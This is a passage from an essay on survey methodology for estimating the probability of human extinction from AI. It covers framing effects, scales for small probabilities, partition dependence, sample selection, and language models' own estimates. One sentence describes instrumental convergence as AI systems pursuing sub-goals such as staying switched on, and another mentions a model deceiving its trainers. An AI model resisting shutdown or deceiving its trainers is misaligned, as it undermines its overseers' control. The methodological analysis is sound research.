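As a comparison for the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to answer the tournament's main questions in percentages. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. These numbers looked ordinary. The 5% fell between the 1% given by the tournament's superforecasters and the 6% given by its experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

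The institute then went back to the same people with a second survey. This time it first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands tails
- 1 in 300,000: lightning kills a given person at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million: a random newborn becomes US president

Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
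|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

One reading is that the percentages were too high. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election odds, where the numbers tend to lie between 5 and 95, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely picks a number that looks small next to those. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give an example from Karger, the institute's research director. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction. Asked whether she meant 0%, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%.

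The examples may instead have made the second answers too low. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may write a number close to those, or guess that the researchers expect a tiny one. Karger's team tested this by removing the rarest examples and asking again. Several people then chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger thinks they may be badly miscalibrated, or may just be trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, they seem to have meant "no likelier than anything here", so the number they gave depended on which examples were listed.

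The low answers also conflict with what astronomers know. Extinction-level asteroid impacts happen at a rate of about 1 in 10 million per year, as quoted earlier, which makes the chance of one by 2100 about 1 in 130,000. So the median respondent put the risk of extinction from all causes at less than a hundredth of the risk from asteroids alone. This is a good reason not to treat the second survey as a correction of the first, though it doesn't show that the 5% is right.

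The ratio of 750,000 compares two medians, and individual respondents may have changed their answers by much less. Suppose 49 people out of 100 say 20% and the other 51 say 5%. If the 51 switch to 1 in 15 million and the 49 still say 20%, the median falls from 5% to 1 in 15 million, but the mean falls only from about 12% to about 10%. Karger says that the public changed its answers a lot, but the medians are compatible with a large minority barely changing theirs.

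### Separating the scale from the examples

The second survey changed the scale and added examples at the same time. It also asked people a question they had already answered, which can suggest to them that their first answer was wrong. To separate these effects, an elicitor would randomly assign new respondents to four groups, one for each combination of scale (old or new) and examples (with or without), and ask each person once.

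| Scale | Examples shown | Answer if only the scale matters | Answer if only the examples matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Common (a die landing on 5, dying in a car accident) | High | High |
| Percentage | Rare (lightning, becoming president) | High | Low |
| 1 in X | Common | Low | High |
| 1 in X | Rare | Low | Low |

The two middle groups are the informative ones. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed roughly these two in the comments. In that proposal, the percentage group would see lightning listed as 0.0003%, while the rarest event shown to the odds group would be dying in a car accident, with a lifetime risk of 1 in 100.

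Two older experiments suggest how much each factor can change estimates on its own. In *Judged Lethality* (1983), Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how deadly various diseases are. People who estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die of it gave a typical answer of about 390. Others estimated how many people survive influenza for each one who dies, which is close to a 1-in-X question, and their answers were equivalent to about 26 per 100,000. For cancer, the gap was about seventyfold. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues changed only the example. They told some people that car accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year and others that electrocution kills 1,000, then asked about other causes of death. The second group's estimates were only a few times lower.

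Combining a seventyfold effect of scale with a fivefold effect of examples gives a factor of 350, which is still about 2,000 times too small. I suspect knowledge explains the difference. People have met influenza and cancer and can reject an absurd answer, but nobody has experienced extinction. If so, the effect should be smaller in people who already have a considered view. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected this of the tournament's experts, and expected superforecasters to be better at converting between percentages and odds. Another commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) could be much smaller in experts and still be large. If their answers fell by only four orders of magnitude, the estimates would still change greatly.

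Some evidence suggests that a percentage scale doesn't stop skilled people from giving small answers. In the XPT, superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. In LEAP's ninth wave, in mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median expert gave it a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow. These people might give different numbers if asked for odds, but Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried that format on experts or superforecasters.

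Katja Grace wrote in October 2025 that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once. The following month, one of LEAP's authors said in a reply to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that the panel includes tests of framing and of the conditions in which people answer, and that results would follow. The institute's summary of the ninth wave reports no results from these tests.

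### Does ESPAI's 5% mean something much smaller?

If college graduates can answer 5% and then 1 in 15 million, the researchers ESPAI surveyed might do the same. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives four reasons to doubt this.

Her first argument is about rounding. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. This answers a narrow version of the worry well, but Khan presumably didn't reach 15% by rounding. Someone who uses a percentage to mean "unlikely" could as easily write 5 as 1, and the college graduates' median was already 5% before anyone showed them a list.

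Grace next asks what respondents meant by 10% or 50% if those who wrote 5% really meant less than 1%. Many gave these higher answers, and she finds it strange to suppose either that they too were confused attempts to write a tiny number, or that many respondents truly held beliefs above 10% and few held beliefs around 5%. I find her first point convincing. The second is weaker, because researchers may fall into two camps, one worried and one dismissive, with few in between.

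Suppose that everyone who answered less than 10% to the general version of the direct extinction question really meant zero. The median would drop from 5% to zero, while the mean would fall from 16.2% but stay above 13%. Half the respondents answered at most 5% and, by the earlier calculation, only about 3% gave an answer between 5% and 10%, so changing all these answers to zero lowers the mean by at most 0.5 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 = 2.8 points. The worry is therefore serious for the median, which AI Impacts and the newspapers usually quote, and minor for the mean and for the share of respondents at 10% or more.

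Grace also objects that a single surprising result is weak grounds for throwing out a survey, and that even if the result holds up, nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. The asteroid comparison supports her second point. The lack of replication supports her first, but ESPAI has not asked its extinction questions as odds, so it has no evidence that its own respondents would resist the effect.

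Finally, she argues that people who think hard about AI must also come across other rare events. If that lowered their estimates, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of very capable machines should give lower answers than the rest. Their answers are similar or somewhat higher. This is the weakest of the four replies. Worried people think about a danger more, which could hide a fall in their estimates. They also do much of their thinking in conversations where everyone quotes percentages, and they can do so for years without comparing the chance of extinction with that of a rare event such as a lightning strike.

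### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

The mean has a different weakness, which comes from people's preference for round numbers. Statisticians call the resulting pile-ups of answers heaping. Most heaping does little damage, since rounding 11% to 10% barely changes the answer. The heap at 50% is more serious because many people who answer 50% don't mean 50%.

Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, traced the excess of 50% answers to ordinary speech, where "it's fifty-fifty" often means "I have no idea", so people who think this write 50 when asked for a number. They found more such answers when people had to produce a number themselves than when they marked a printed scale, which shows other possible answers. These answers can greatly inflate estimates for rare events. In a large US survey from 1997, teenagers put their chance of dying within the next year at almost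 one in five on average, when the true figure was below one in a thousand, partly because so many of them answered 50%.

If one in ten respondents to a survey about extinction writes 50% to mean "don't know", their answers add five percentage points to the mean, which would be nearly a third of ESPAI's 16.2%. The median would probably not change, as long as these people's answers would otherwise have been spread across the range. The problem is easy to see in a histogram. If 50% is common while 40% and 60% are rare, most of the people who answered 50% probably didn't choose it by weighing evidence.

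Surveyors have tried several remedies. The US Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans about their future, follows up an answer of 50% by asking whether the person thinks the two outcomes are equally likely or is just unsure. Many say they are unsure. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents in advance that 50% means something is equally likely to happen or not, and 0% means it is certain not to happen. Defining 50% should help, but defining 0% could backfire with tail outcomes. A careful person who thinks extinction is nearly impossible now has a reason to avoid 0, and may write 1 unless told that decimals are allowed.

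Replacing numbers with words such as "very unlikely" would probably make matters worse. Mandel and Irwin (2023) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. People who saw numbers, with or without words, were better at telling low probabilities from high ones than people who saw only words, and their answers clustered less at 50%. Mandel and Irwin studied how people interpret probabilities, so the result applies only by analogy to how people state them.

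### Scales for small probabilities

An ordinary line from 0 to 100% has almost no room for small answers. On a 10-centimetre line, everything below 1% has to fit into the first millimetre. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer specialists who had to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They complained that the line gave them very little to go by, and when they put several marks on one line, they tended to space them attractively. The researchers eventually switched to a scale labelled with both words and numbers.

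A survey can offer more response options at the low end of the scale. Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer (2011), in *Assessing Small Non-Zero Perceptions of Chance*, asked people how likely they were to catch swine flu and to die from it if they did. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% got a second question with finer options inside that range. Fewer people then gave 0%, and the revised answers predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour better than the originals had, which is evidence that the small answers were informative. But the procedure only helps people whose first answer is in that range. A respondent who writes 5% to mean "hardly any chance" never sees the second question, so for extinction the cutoff should be higher, perhaps 10%.

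A logarithmic scale magnifies the whole lower range. Each step along it divides the probability by ten, so the distance from 10% to 1% is the same as from 0.01% to 0.001%. Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed a scale for a related purpose, telling the public how unlikely a predicted event is without using terms like 10⁻⁵. When experts answer on a logarithmic scale, the designer's choice of where it stops can affect their answers, because people who are unsure tend to mark the middle. The middle is 50% on a linear scale from 0 to 100%, but about 1 in 3,000 on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10 million to certainty. If the designer extends the logarithmic scale to 1 in a billion, the answer of someone who marks the middle falls tenfold, to about 1 in 30,000.

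Risk ladders have the same weakness. A ladder ranks known risks, with the most likely at the top, and people place the new risk among them. In *High Risk or Low*, Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller (1994) showed people the same level of a hazard at different heights on a ladder. Those who saw it higher up felt more threatened. Karger's respondents did something similar in the other direction when they took the bottom number of whatever list they got.

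Odds avoid the cramped line, but the 1-in-X form confuses people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 700 is the bigger risk because it is the bigger number. A respondent who wants to express more alarm could make the same mistake and type a larger X. Fixing the bottom number, as in "how many chances in a million?", prevents this, but people must then imagine a million cases. The cancer specialists struggled to picture even a hundred patients of a particular kind, because the disease was rare where they worked, and a million possible futures for humanity are surely harder to picture.

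Respondents can compare risks without giving any numbers. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris 2023) describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to ask whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as a lightning strike. A few such questions narrow the answer. If a respondent thinks extinction is more likely than death by lightning but less likely than death in a car accident, their probability lies between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 100, and the next question can use a risk of around 1 in 5,000.

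Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking her a question with a known answer, how likely a person in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After Karger gave her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and moved to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. One person proves little, as Karger noted, but the example of a rare event raised her answer more than tenfold and brought it closer to the truth, so examples don't necessarily make people answer lower.

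The comparison worked because Rodriguez knew something about both bees and lightning. People may have no basis for ranking extinction against a familiar risk. They may also misjudge the familiar risk unless the survey includes its size. A reader of Morris's post suggested avoiding familiar risks by first asking for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrowing it down. This is easy to explain, but it is again difficult to decide where the list ends.

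Nobody can check which scale gives the most accurate probability of extinction, so researchers have to test scales on rare events with known frequencies, such as accidents involving lightning or falling fridges. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind with the institute. Karger reported that some ways of asking were producing more accurate small probabilities than others, though with only a few hundred people so far. Morris mentions two further tests, which check whether forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict each other and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. There is no good reason to use a scale for extinction if it gives inaccurate probabilities for everyday accidents. Even a scale that works for accidents might still fail for extinction, since respondents can reason about lightning from ordinary experience.

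### How many categories to offer

The elicitor also chooses how many possibilities to list. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that wording can affect how many possibilities people have in mind. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions describe the same event, but the first group's answers were higher and tended towards one half, while the second group's tended towards one seventh.

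Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by giving each listed possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their experiments found the same bias when people assigned probabilities to ranges of a quantity. Dividing one part of the scale into more intervals raised the total probability people gave to that part. The bias was smaller in people who knew more about the subject, but even specialists in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, showed it. AI researchers know a lot about AI but not much about extinction, so it isn't obvious how much their expertise reduces the bias.

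Listing more categories can also raise a total by reminding people of things. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built their support theory on this effect. In their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain support, the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. The theory's main claim is that unpacking a description into its parts tends to increase its support, even though the event stays the same. In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a person who had recently died in the US had died of natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When they asked instead about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

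The two effects usually occur together, because an elicitor who unpacks a category also adds boxes. The Sunday experiment separates them fairly well, since neither wording names a new reason why Sunday might be hot, so reminding people of causes can't explain the difference. Because of both effects, an extinction survey that lists engineered viruses, nuclear war, runaway AI and "other AI causes" separately will probably produce a larger total than one that asks about AI as a whole. They are also reasons to be careful with fault trees, which split a failure into a long list of causes.

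A small calculation shows what equal shares could do to ESPAI's two kinds of question. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of a real belief p and the equal share (20% with five categories, 50% with two), with weight w on the equal share. To reproduce the two means from 2023, 9% and 16.2%, we need

(1 − w)p + 20w = 9

(1 − w)p + 50w = 16.2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 30w = 7.2, so w = 0.24. Then 0.76p = 9 − 4.8 = 4.2, and p is about 5.5%.

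The figure of 5.5% for researchers' real average is only an illustration. Two equations with two unknowns will fit almost any pair of means, so the good fit is no evidence for the model. The calculation also assumes that both questions ask about the same event, which is doubtful. The most important problem is that both medians were 5%. If everyone put a weight of 0.24 on the equal share, the medians would be 7.2 points apart, like the means, and nobody could answer the direct question with less than 12%.

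A different version of the model does better. Suppose 24% of respondents have no idea and write the equal share, which is 20% on the five-category question and 50% on the direct one, while everyone else writes their belief. The means come out the same, and the medians needn't move, because both 20% and 50% lie above them. But the share of respondents answering 10% or more should then also be the same for both questions, and it was 38% for one and 47% for the other. So this can't be the whole explanation either. This version also predicts a large spike at exactly 20% on the five-category question and another at exactly 50% on the direct one, which anyone with the individual answers could check.

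A better test would change only the number of categories. ESPAI could show half its respondents the usual five. For the other half, it could split "extremely bad" into extinction, permanent disempowerment and other equally bad outcomes. Three of the seven categories would then be catastrophic, so equal probabilities for all seven would give catastrophe 43%. With the weight and belief from the calculation, the average total for catastrophe would rise from 9% to about 14.5%. If it stayed near 9%, partition dependence would be a poor explanation for the gap between ESPAI's questions.

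Some methods avoid preset categories. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how LEAP asks about quantities such as investment or electricity use. Panelists give three values, which they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) gets similar information by asking for several predictions of the same quantity, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. If the penalty for guessing too low is three times the penalty for guessing too high, your best prediction is the value you think the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below. In their laboratory experiment, this method took people less time than filling in probabilities for preset intervals, and they found it less difficult.

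These methods work well in the middle of the range but give little information about the tails. Someone who gives a 5% chance to AI killing everyone, and otherwise expects it to kill few people, would name small death tolls at the 25%, 50% and 75% points, so their answers wouldn't show the 5% chance of extinction. To capture it, the elicitor would have to ask for the 99% point, which is just as hard as the original question for someone who can't tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

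Nested thresholds are more promising. The XPT asked about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of people and about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but about nothing in between. Another reader of Morris's post pointed out that 5,000 survivors means a loss of 99.99994% of humanity, and suspected that many forecasters were picturing something more like 99%. Asking separately about losses of more than 10%, 90%, 99% and 99.99% would show whether they were. Each question is yes-or-no, so the equal share stays at 50% however many the elicitor adds, and the probabilities should not increase as the threshold rises.

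### A format for the specimen question

For the example question about the number of living humans falling below 5,000, I would ask for a percentage, say that decimals are welcome, and put a separate "don't know" button beside the box. I would then show the respondent their answer in other forms and ask whether it still looks right. For 5%, the survey might show "50,000 chances in a million, or slightly less likely than a coin landing heads four times in a row". For 0.1%, the comparison would be ten heads in a row, and for 1 in a million, twenty.

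A run of heads can always be made longer to represent a smaller probability, and it doesn't involve death, lightning or anything else people may misjudge. The survey also shows each person only the run that matches their own answer, so nobody reads about a 1-in-10-million event unless they have already given a probability that small. Someone who wrote 5% to mean "practically impossible" can then notice that four heads in a row isn't that surprising. The survey should save both the original and the revised answer, because large revisions suggest that the first number meant little.

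This format is also untested and may have its own biases, so the elicitor should give it to a random half of the respondents and ask the other half for chances in a million from the start. If the two groups' medians differ by a factor of a thousand, the published result should include both.

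## Choosing whom to ask

The median answer to much the same question about human extinction has ranged from 5% to about 50%, depending on who answered it.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same, in the same words | 10% | 10.2% |
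| 59 attendees of a summit on existential security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34.1% |
| 89 people at a public event at Harvard, March 2026 | The AI authors' question, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The AI authors are the ESPAI respondents who saw the general version of the direct extinction question. The summit's organisers didn't mention AI in their question, so the attendees' answers also cover pandemics and nuclear war. But ESPAI's respondents averaged 14.4% for the next hundred years, so other causes would have to make up more than half of the attendees' 34.1% to explain the difference. Chance is an even poorer explanation, since the AI authors' mean of 16.2% and the attendees' 34.1% are more than five standard errors apart. The lowest of the attendees' 59 answers was 5%, which is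 the median among AI authors.

The Harvard figure is harder to interpret. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who attended Nate Soares's talk on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, five of which lay above 20%. If they had picked at random, the mean would have been 50%, and 57% would have chosen a range at 40% or higher. The actual figures before the talk were 50.5% and 57%. Most respondents chose the same range again an hour later, so they weren't picking at random, but the list of ranges may have shaped the result as much as their beliefs did.

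A cleaner comparison comes from three groups who saw an identically worded statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 70% of American voters in 2023 and 93% of the event's audience before the talk began. Opinion may have shifted between those years, but the audience had also chosen to spend an evening hearing about the subject.

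The audience's median estimate rose to the 60–80% range after the talk. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the topic raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. An elicitor who recruits newcomers is therefore partly measuring the effect of the last argument they heard.

### Why people who work on the risk rate it higher

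People choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers all know the same things, but 100 of them put the risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%. A third of the first group and 1% of the second move into safety research. The safety field now has 33 people who say 30% and nine who say 2%, so its median is 30%. The median of the original 1,000 was 2%, and the difference is due to who moved, since nobody has learned anything new.

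A survey of people who publish AI research may also miss some of the most worried people, because someone who thinks that building powerful AI is likely to kill everyone has a reason not to build it. Kestin and Soares mention this as one reason ESPAI's estimates might be too low.

The summit's organisers narrowed the sample further by inviting people who work on existential risk, and the published results cover only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their views, given them memos arguing for those views, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the group was selected but said many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

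The other explanation for the high estimates is that people who study the risk know more about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence for this. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted, and asked them to rate their familiarity with eight concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The people least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts.

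Field suggests that better explanation of the concepts might therefore help. But worried people read more about what worries them, so the correlation would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind. Some of his test items also measure membership of a community. A person can understand the case for concern without knowing the term "coherent extrapolated volition", which 77% of respondents had never heard of or knew only by name. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme.

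The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, especially with difficult ones such as Markov random fields. So neither group knows more about every area of AI. To separate the effects of learning from those of selection, someone would have to survey students before they choose a specialism and again some years later.

Who runs a survey also affects who replies. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in the early 2010s. Two of the groups had attended conferences that the pair organised, and they replied at higher rates than the other two, most of whose members probably didn't know the pair. Participants from one of the conferences, on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly did no technical work and often doubted that progress would be easy. The combined figure for all four groups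 therefore depends on how many people from each replied.

Respondents may also adjust their answers to suit the surveyor. In the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the person who ran the survey wrote that his job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have affected the results. A commenter was surprised by how large such influences seemed to be.

### Who answered ESPAI

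ESPAI avoids some of these problems by inviting every author it can reach from a fixed list of publication venues, whatever they think about extinction. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from six venues and found 18,459 working email addresses. They got 2,778 replies, or 15%. They offered $50 for taking part, after a paid group in a pilot responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid one.

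Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that ESPAI's list of venues leaves out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Nobody has shown how much including them would change the answers. Until someone does, it is more accurate to attribute ESPAI's results to researchers who published at six venues than to "AI researchers" in general.

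A more common objection is that worried people are more eager to answer. Katja Grace responds at length in the AI Impacts FAQ. The survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If unconcerned researchers had found the questions absurd, more should have quit partway through.

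Even a vague invitation shows who sent it. In 2022 Grace varied the affiliations and logos on the invitations, including MIRI's, and every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace argues that there is little reason to please a funder because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the funding went on payments meant to reduce bias.

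Grace's best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. The survey asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Among those who answered "very little" or "a little" (meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times), the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People with so little interest in the topic are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm about AI.

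This rules out the idea that campaigners produced the 5% median by flooding the survey. The result is also awkward, because people who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same median as the whole sample. Perhaps the risk is obvious after a moment's thought, or perhaps people just write 5% when they mean "unlikely but serious".

Respondents who had thought a lot had a somewhat higher median on the direct question, 9%. On the five-category question, the difference was probably modest: 41% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. A table in an appendix by Grace and colleagues puts the first figure at 71%, but another table in the same appendix gives that group a median of 5% for the category, so at most half of them can have gone above 5%. The 71% was probably swapped with the 41% listed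 for "extremely good" outcomes.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these differences have little effect on the median. Respondents in academia and those in industry both had a median of 5% on the direct question. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, so reaching more of them would, if anything, raise the overall median.

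### How much bias it would take

The remaining possibility is that unconcerned people were a little less likely to reply, whatever their job or country. Even a small difference could have raised the median. On the five-category question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The survey would have produced the same figure if only half of all the authors contacted would have given that answer, and about 17% of that half and about 13% of the other half replied. With any larger difference in reply rates, the true median would be below 5%.

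Such a difference could plausibly arise even with a vague invitation. People who expect AI to transform the world may find a survey about its future more interesting than people who expect it to remain a useful kind of software do, even if they have never thought about extinction. Comparing jobs, regions and citation counts wouldn't reveal this. The low dropout rate wouldn't either, because people who never open the survey aren't counted as dropouts.

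Others refuse because they object to the exercise, as Thomas Dietterich did. Grace estimates that such objections could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, but thinks even that is unlikely. If it were 10%, and all of them would have answered below 5%, the share of authors at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%. The median would still be at least 5%, as she says, but it would drop below that if objectors made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. Her estimate comes from a 2024 poll in which twelve people explained why they hadn't taken part. Two of them (17%) mentioned consequences they expected from such research, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to establish a rate.

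About 1,560 authors gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They are more than 8% of everyone contacted, so even if all the non-respondents would have answered zero, the survey supports Grace's point that some people in AI worry about extinction. It is much weaker evidence that the typical author puts the chance of such outcomes at 5%.

A low response rate is normal for this kind of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis suggesting that around 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. It also reports that the open-ended survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation had a response rate of 4%, though AI Impacts runs a competing survey and is not a neutral source. At that rate, differences between people who reply and people who don't can affect the results even more.

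### Knowledge of AI and skill at forecasting

Even if every author had replied, it would still be unclear why their estimates deserve special weight. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as the researchers know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. Shendruk argues that an expert's p(doom) rests on reputation alone. She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

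Shendruk supports this with Grace and colleagues' own admission that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly. She leaves out their next point, that familiarity with the technology still puts AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Both points can be true, because a researcher may know better than most people how a model could deceive its trainers and still be bad at turning that knowledge into a probability.

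AI researchers' knowledge also covers only part of the question. To estimate the chance that AI kills nearly everyone, it helps to know how AI systems are likely to develop, whether people could control them, how governments behave in an emergency, how a pathogen spreads and how many people would survive on remote islands. AI researchers have no particular advantage on the last three, and an epidemiologist may not know whether AI is a realistic threat.

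Forecasters with good records are skilled at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, but they earned those records on short-run questions and may know little about AI. So an elicitor can't decide whether to believe the XPT's superforecasters or its AI experts from the gap between their forecasts alone.

### Why 241 similar answers are not 241 pieces of evidence

Language models disagreed less than human experts on ESPAI's general question, so it may be tempting to prefer them. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 models from 33 developers. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for ESPAI's respondents.

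The narrow spread is less impressive because the models did not reach their answers separately. Each answer can be treated as the true probability plus two errors, one shared by all the models and one specific to that model. The spread comes only from the model-specific errors, and averaging reduces only those. If all the models learned from the same mistaken sources, they could all give the same wrong answer.

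A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large group. If the errors of any two models have correlation r, averaging n of them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the answers of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two independent answers. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to fewer than ten. Nobody knows the actual correlation for a question like this, but there are good reasons to expect a high one. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including news stories about p(doom) and probably ESPAI's results, and they use similar methods to shape how the models answer. Kauk found references to surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like in 18% of the models' explanations. Counting such an answer alongside ESPAI would partly count ESPAI twice.

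The models' answers have also become more alike. Their standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for those released from then on, with no clear change in the average. Kauk notes that this could come from shared training data or from models having better information about their own abilities, but his data can't show which. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive end. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may identify more danger, or they may just have memorized more of what people have written about it.

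The models' task also differed from the researchers'. Kauk's prompt included ESPAI's question word for word, but then described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe and asked the model to choose the most likely. Lists of causes tend to raise people's estimates, and this one may have raised the models' estimates too. Running the question again without the list would be an easy way to check.

Human experts also read each other's estimates, so their errors correlate. The wide spread of their estimates at least shows readers that the answer is uncertain, though it doesn't make the experts more accurate than the models. Kauk observes that the models, by contrast, may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

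### Composing and describing a panel

An elicitor should define the experts by a rule that a stranger could apply, such as having published at certain venues, then invite everyone who meets it or a random sample of them. Choosing people by reputation or acquaintance makes the result depend on whom the elicitor knows or has heard of. The invitation should be vague about the danger, and the payment should be large enough to attract people who don't care about the topic.

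Using a single selection rule would miss some people whose knowledge bears on extinction. A better panel would use a separate rule for each group it recruits: machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, specialists in pandemics and nuclear war, and forecasters with a track record. It should also include people who studied the arguments for concern and rejected them, since they are the most likely to be missing from a panel of safety researchers.

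The elicitor should publish each group's answers separately, because a combined figure depends on how many people are in each group. Pooling ESPAI's 1,321 respondents with the 59 summit attendees gives a mean of 17%, while weighting the two groups equally gives 25%. Language models' answers should also be reported separately, and adding more models shouldn't increase their combined weight.

To measure non-response bias, Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50. If offering $300 to a random tenth of invitees raised their response rate from 15% to 40%, the elicitor could compare their answers with those of the other respondents. A lower median probability in the better-paid group would suggest that the usual respondents are more worried than their colleagues. A similar median would be reassuring, though the views of the 60% who still didn't respond would remain unknown.

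Readers also need to know how many people the elicitor contacted, how many replied and finished, who ran and paid for the survey, and what respondents had read or heard just before answering. The headline should name the group. "Half of the 1,321 AI authors who answered gave 5% or less" is clumsier than "AI experts say 5%", but it identifies who answered.

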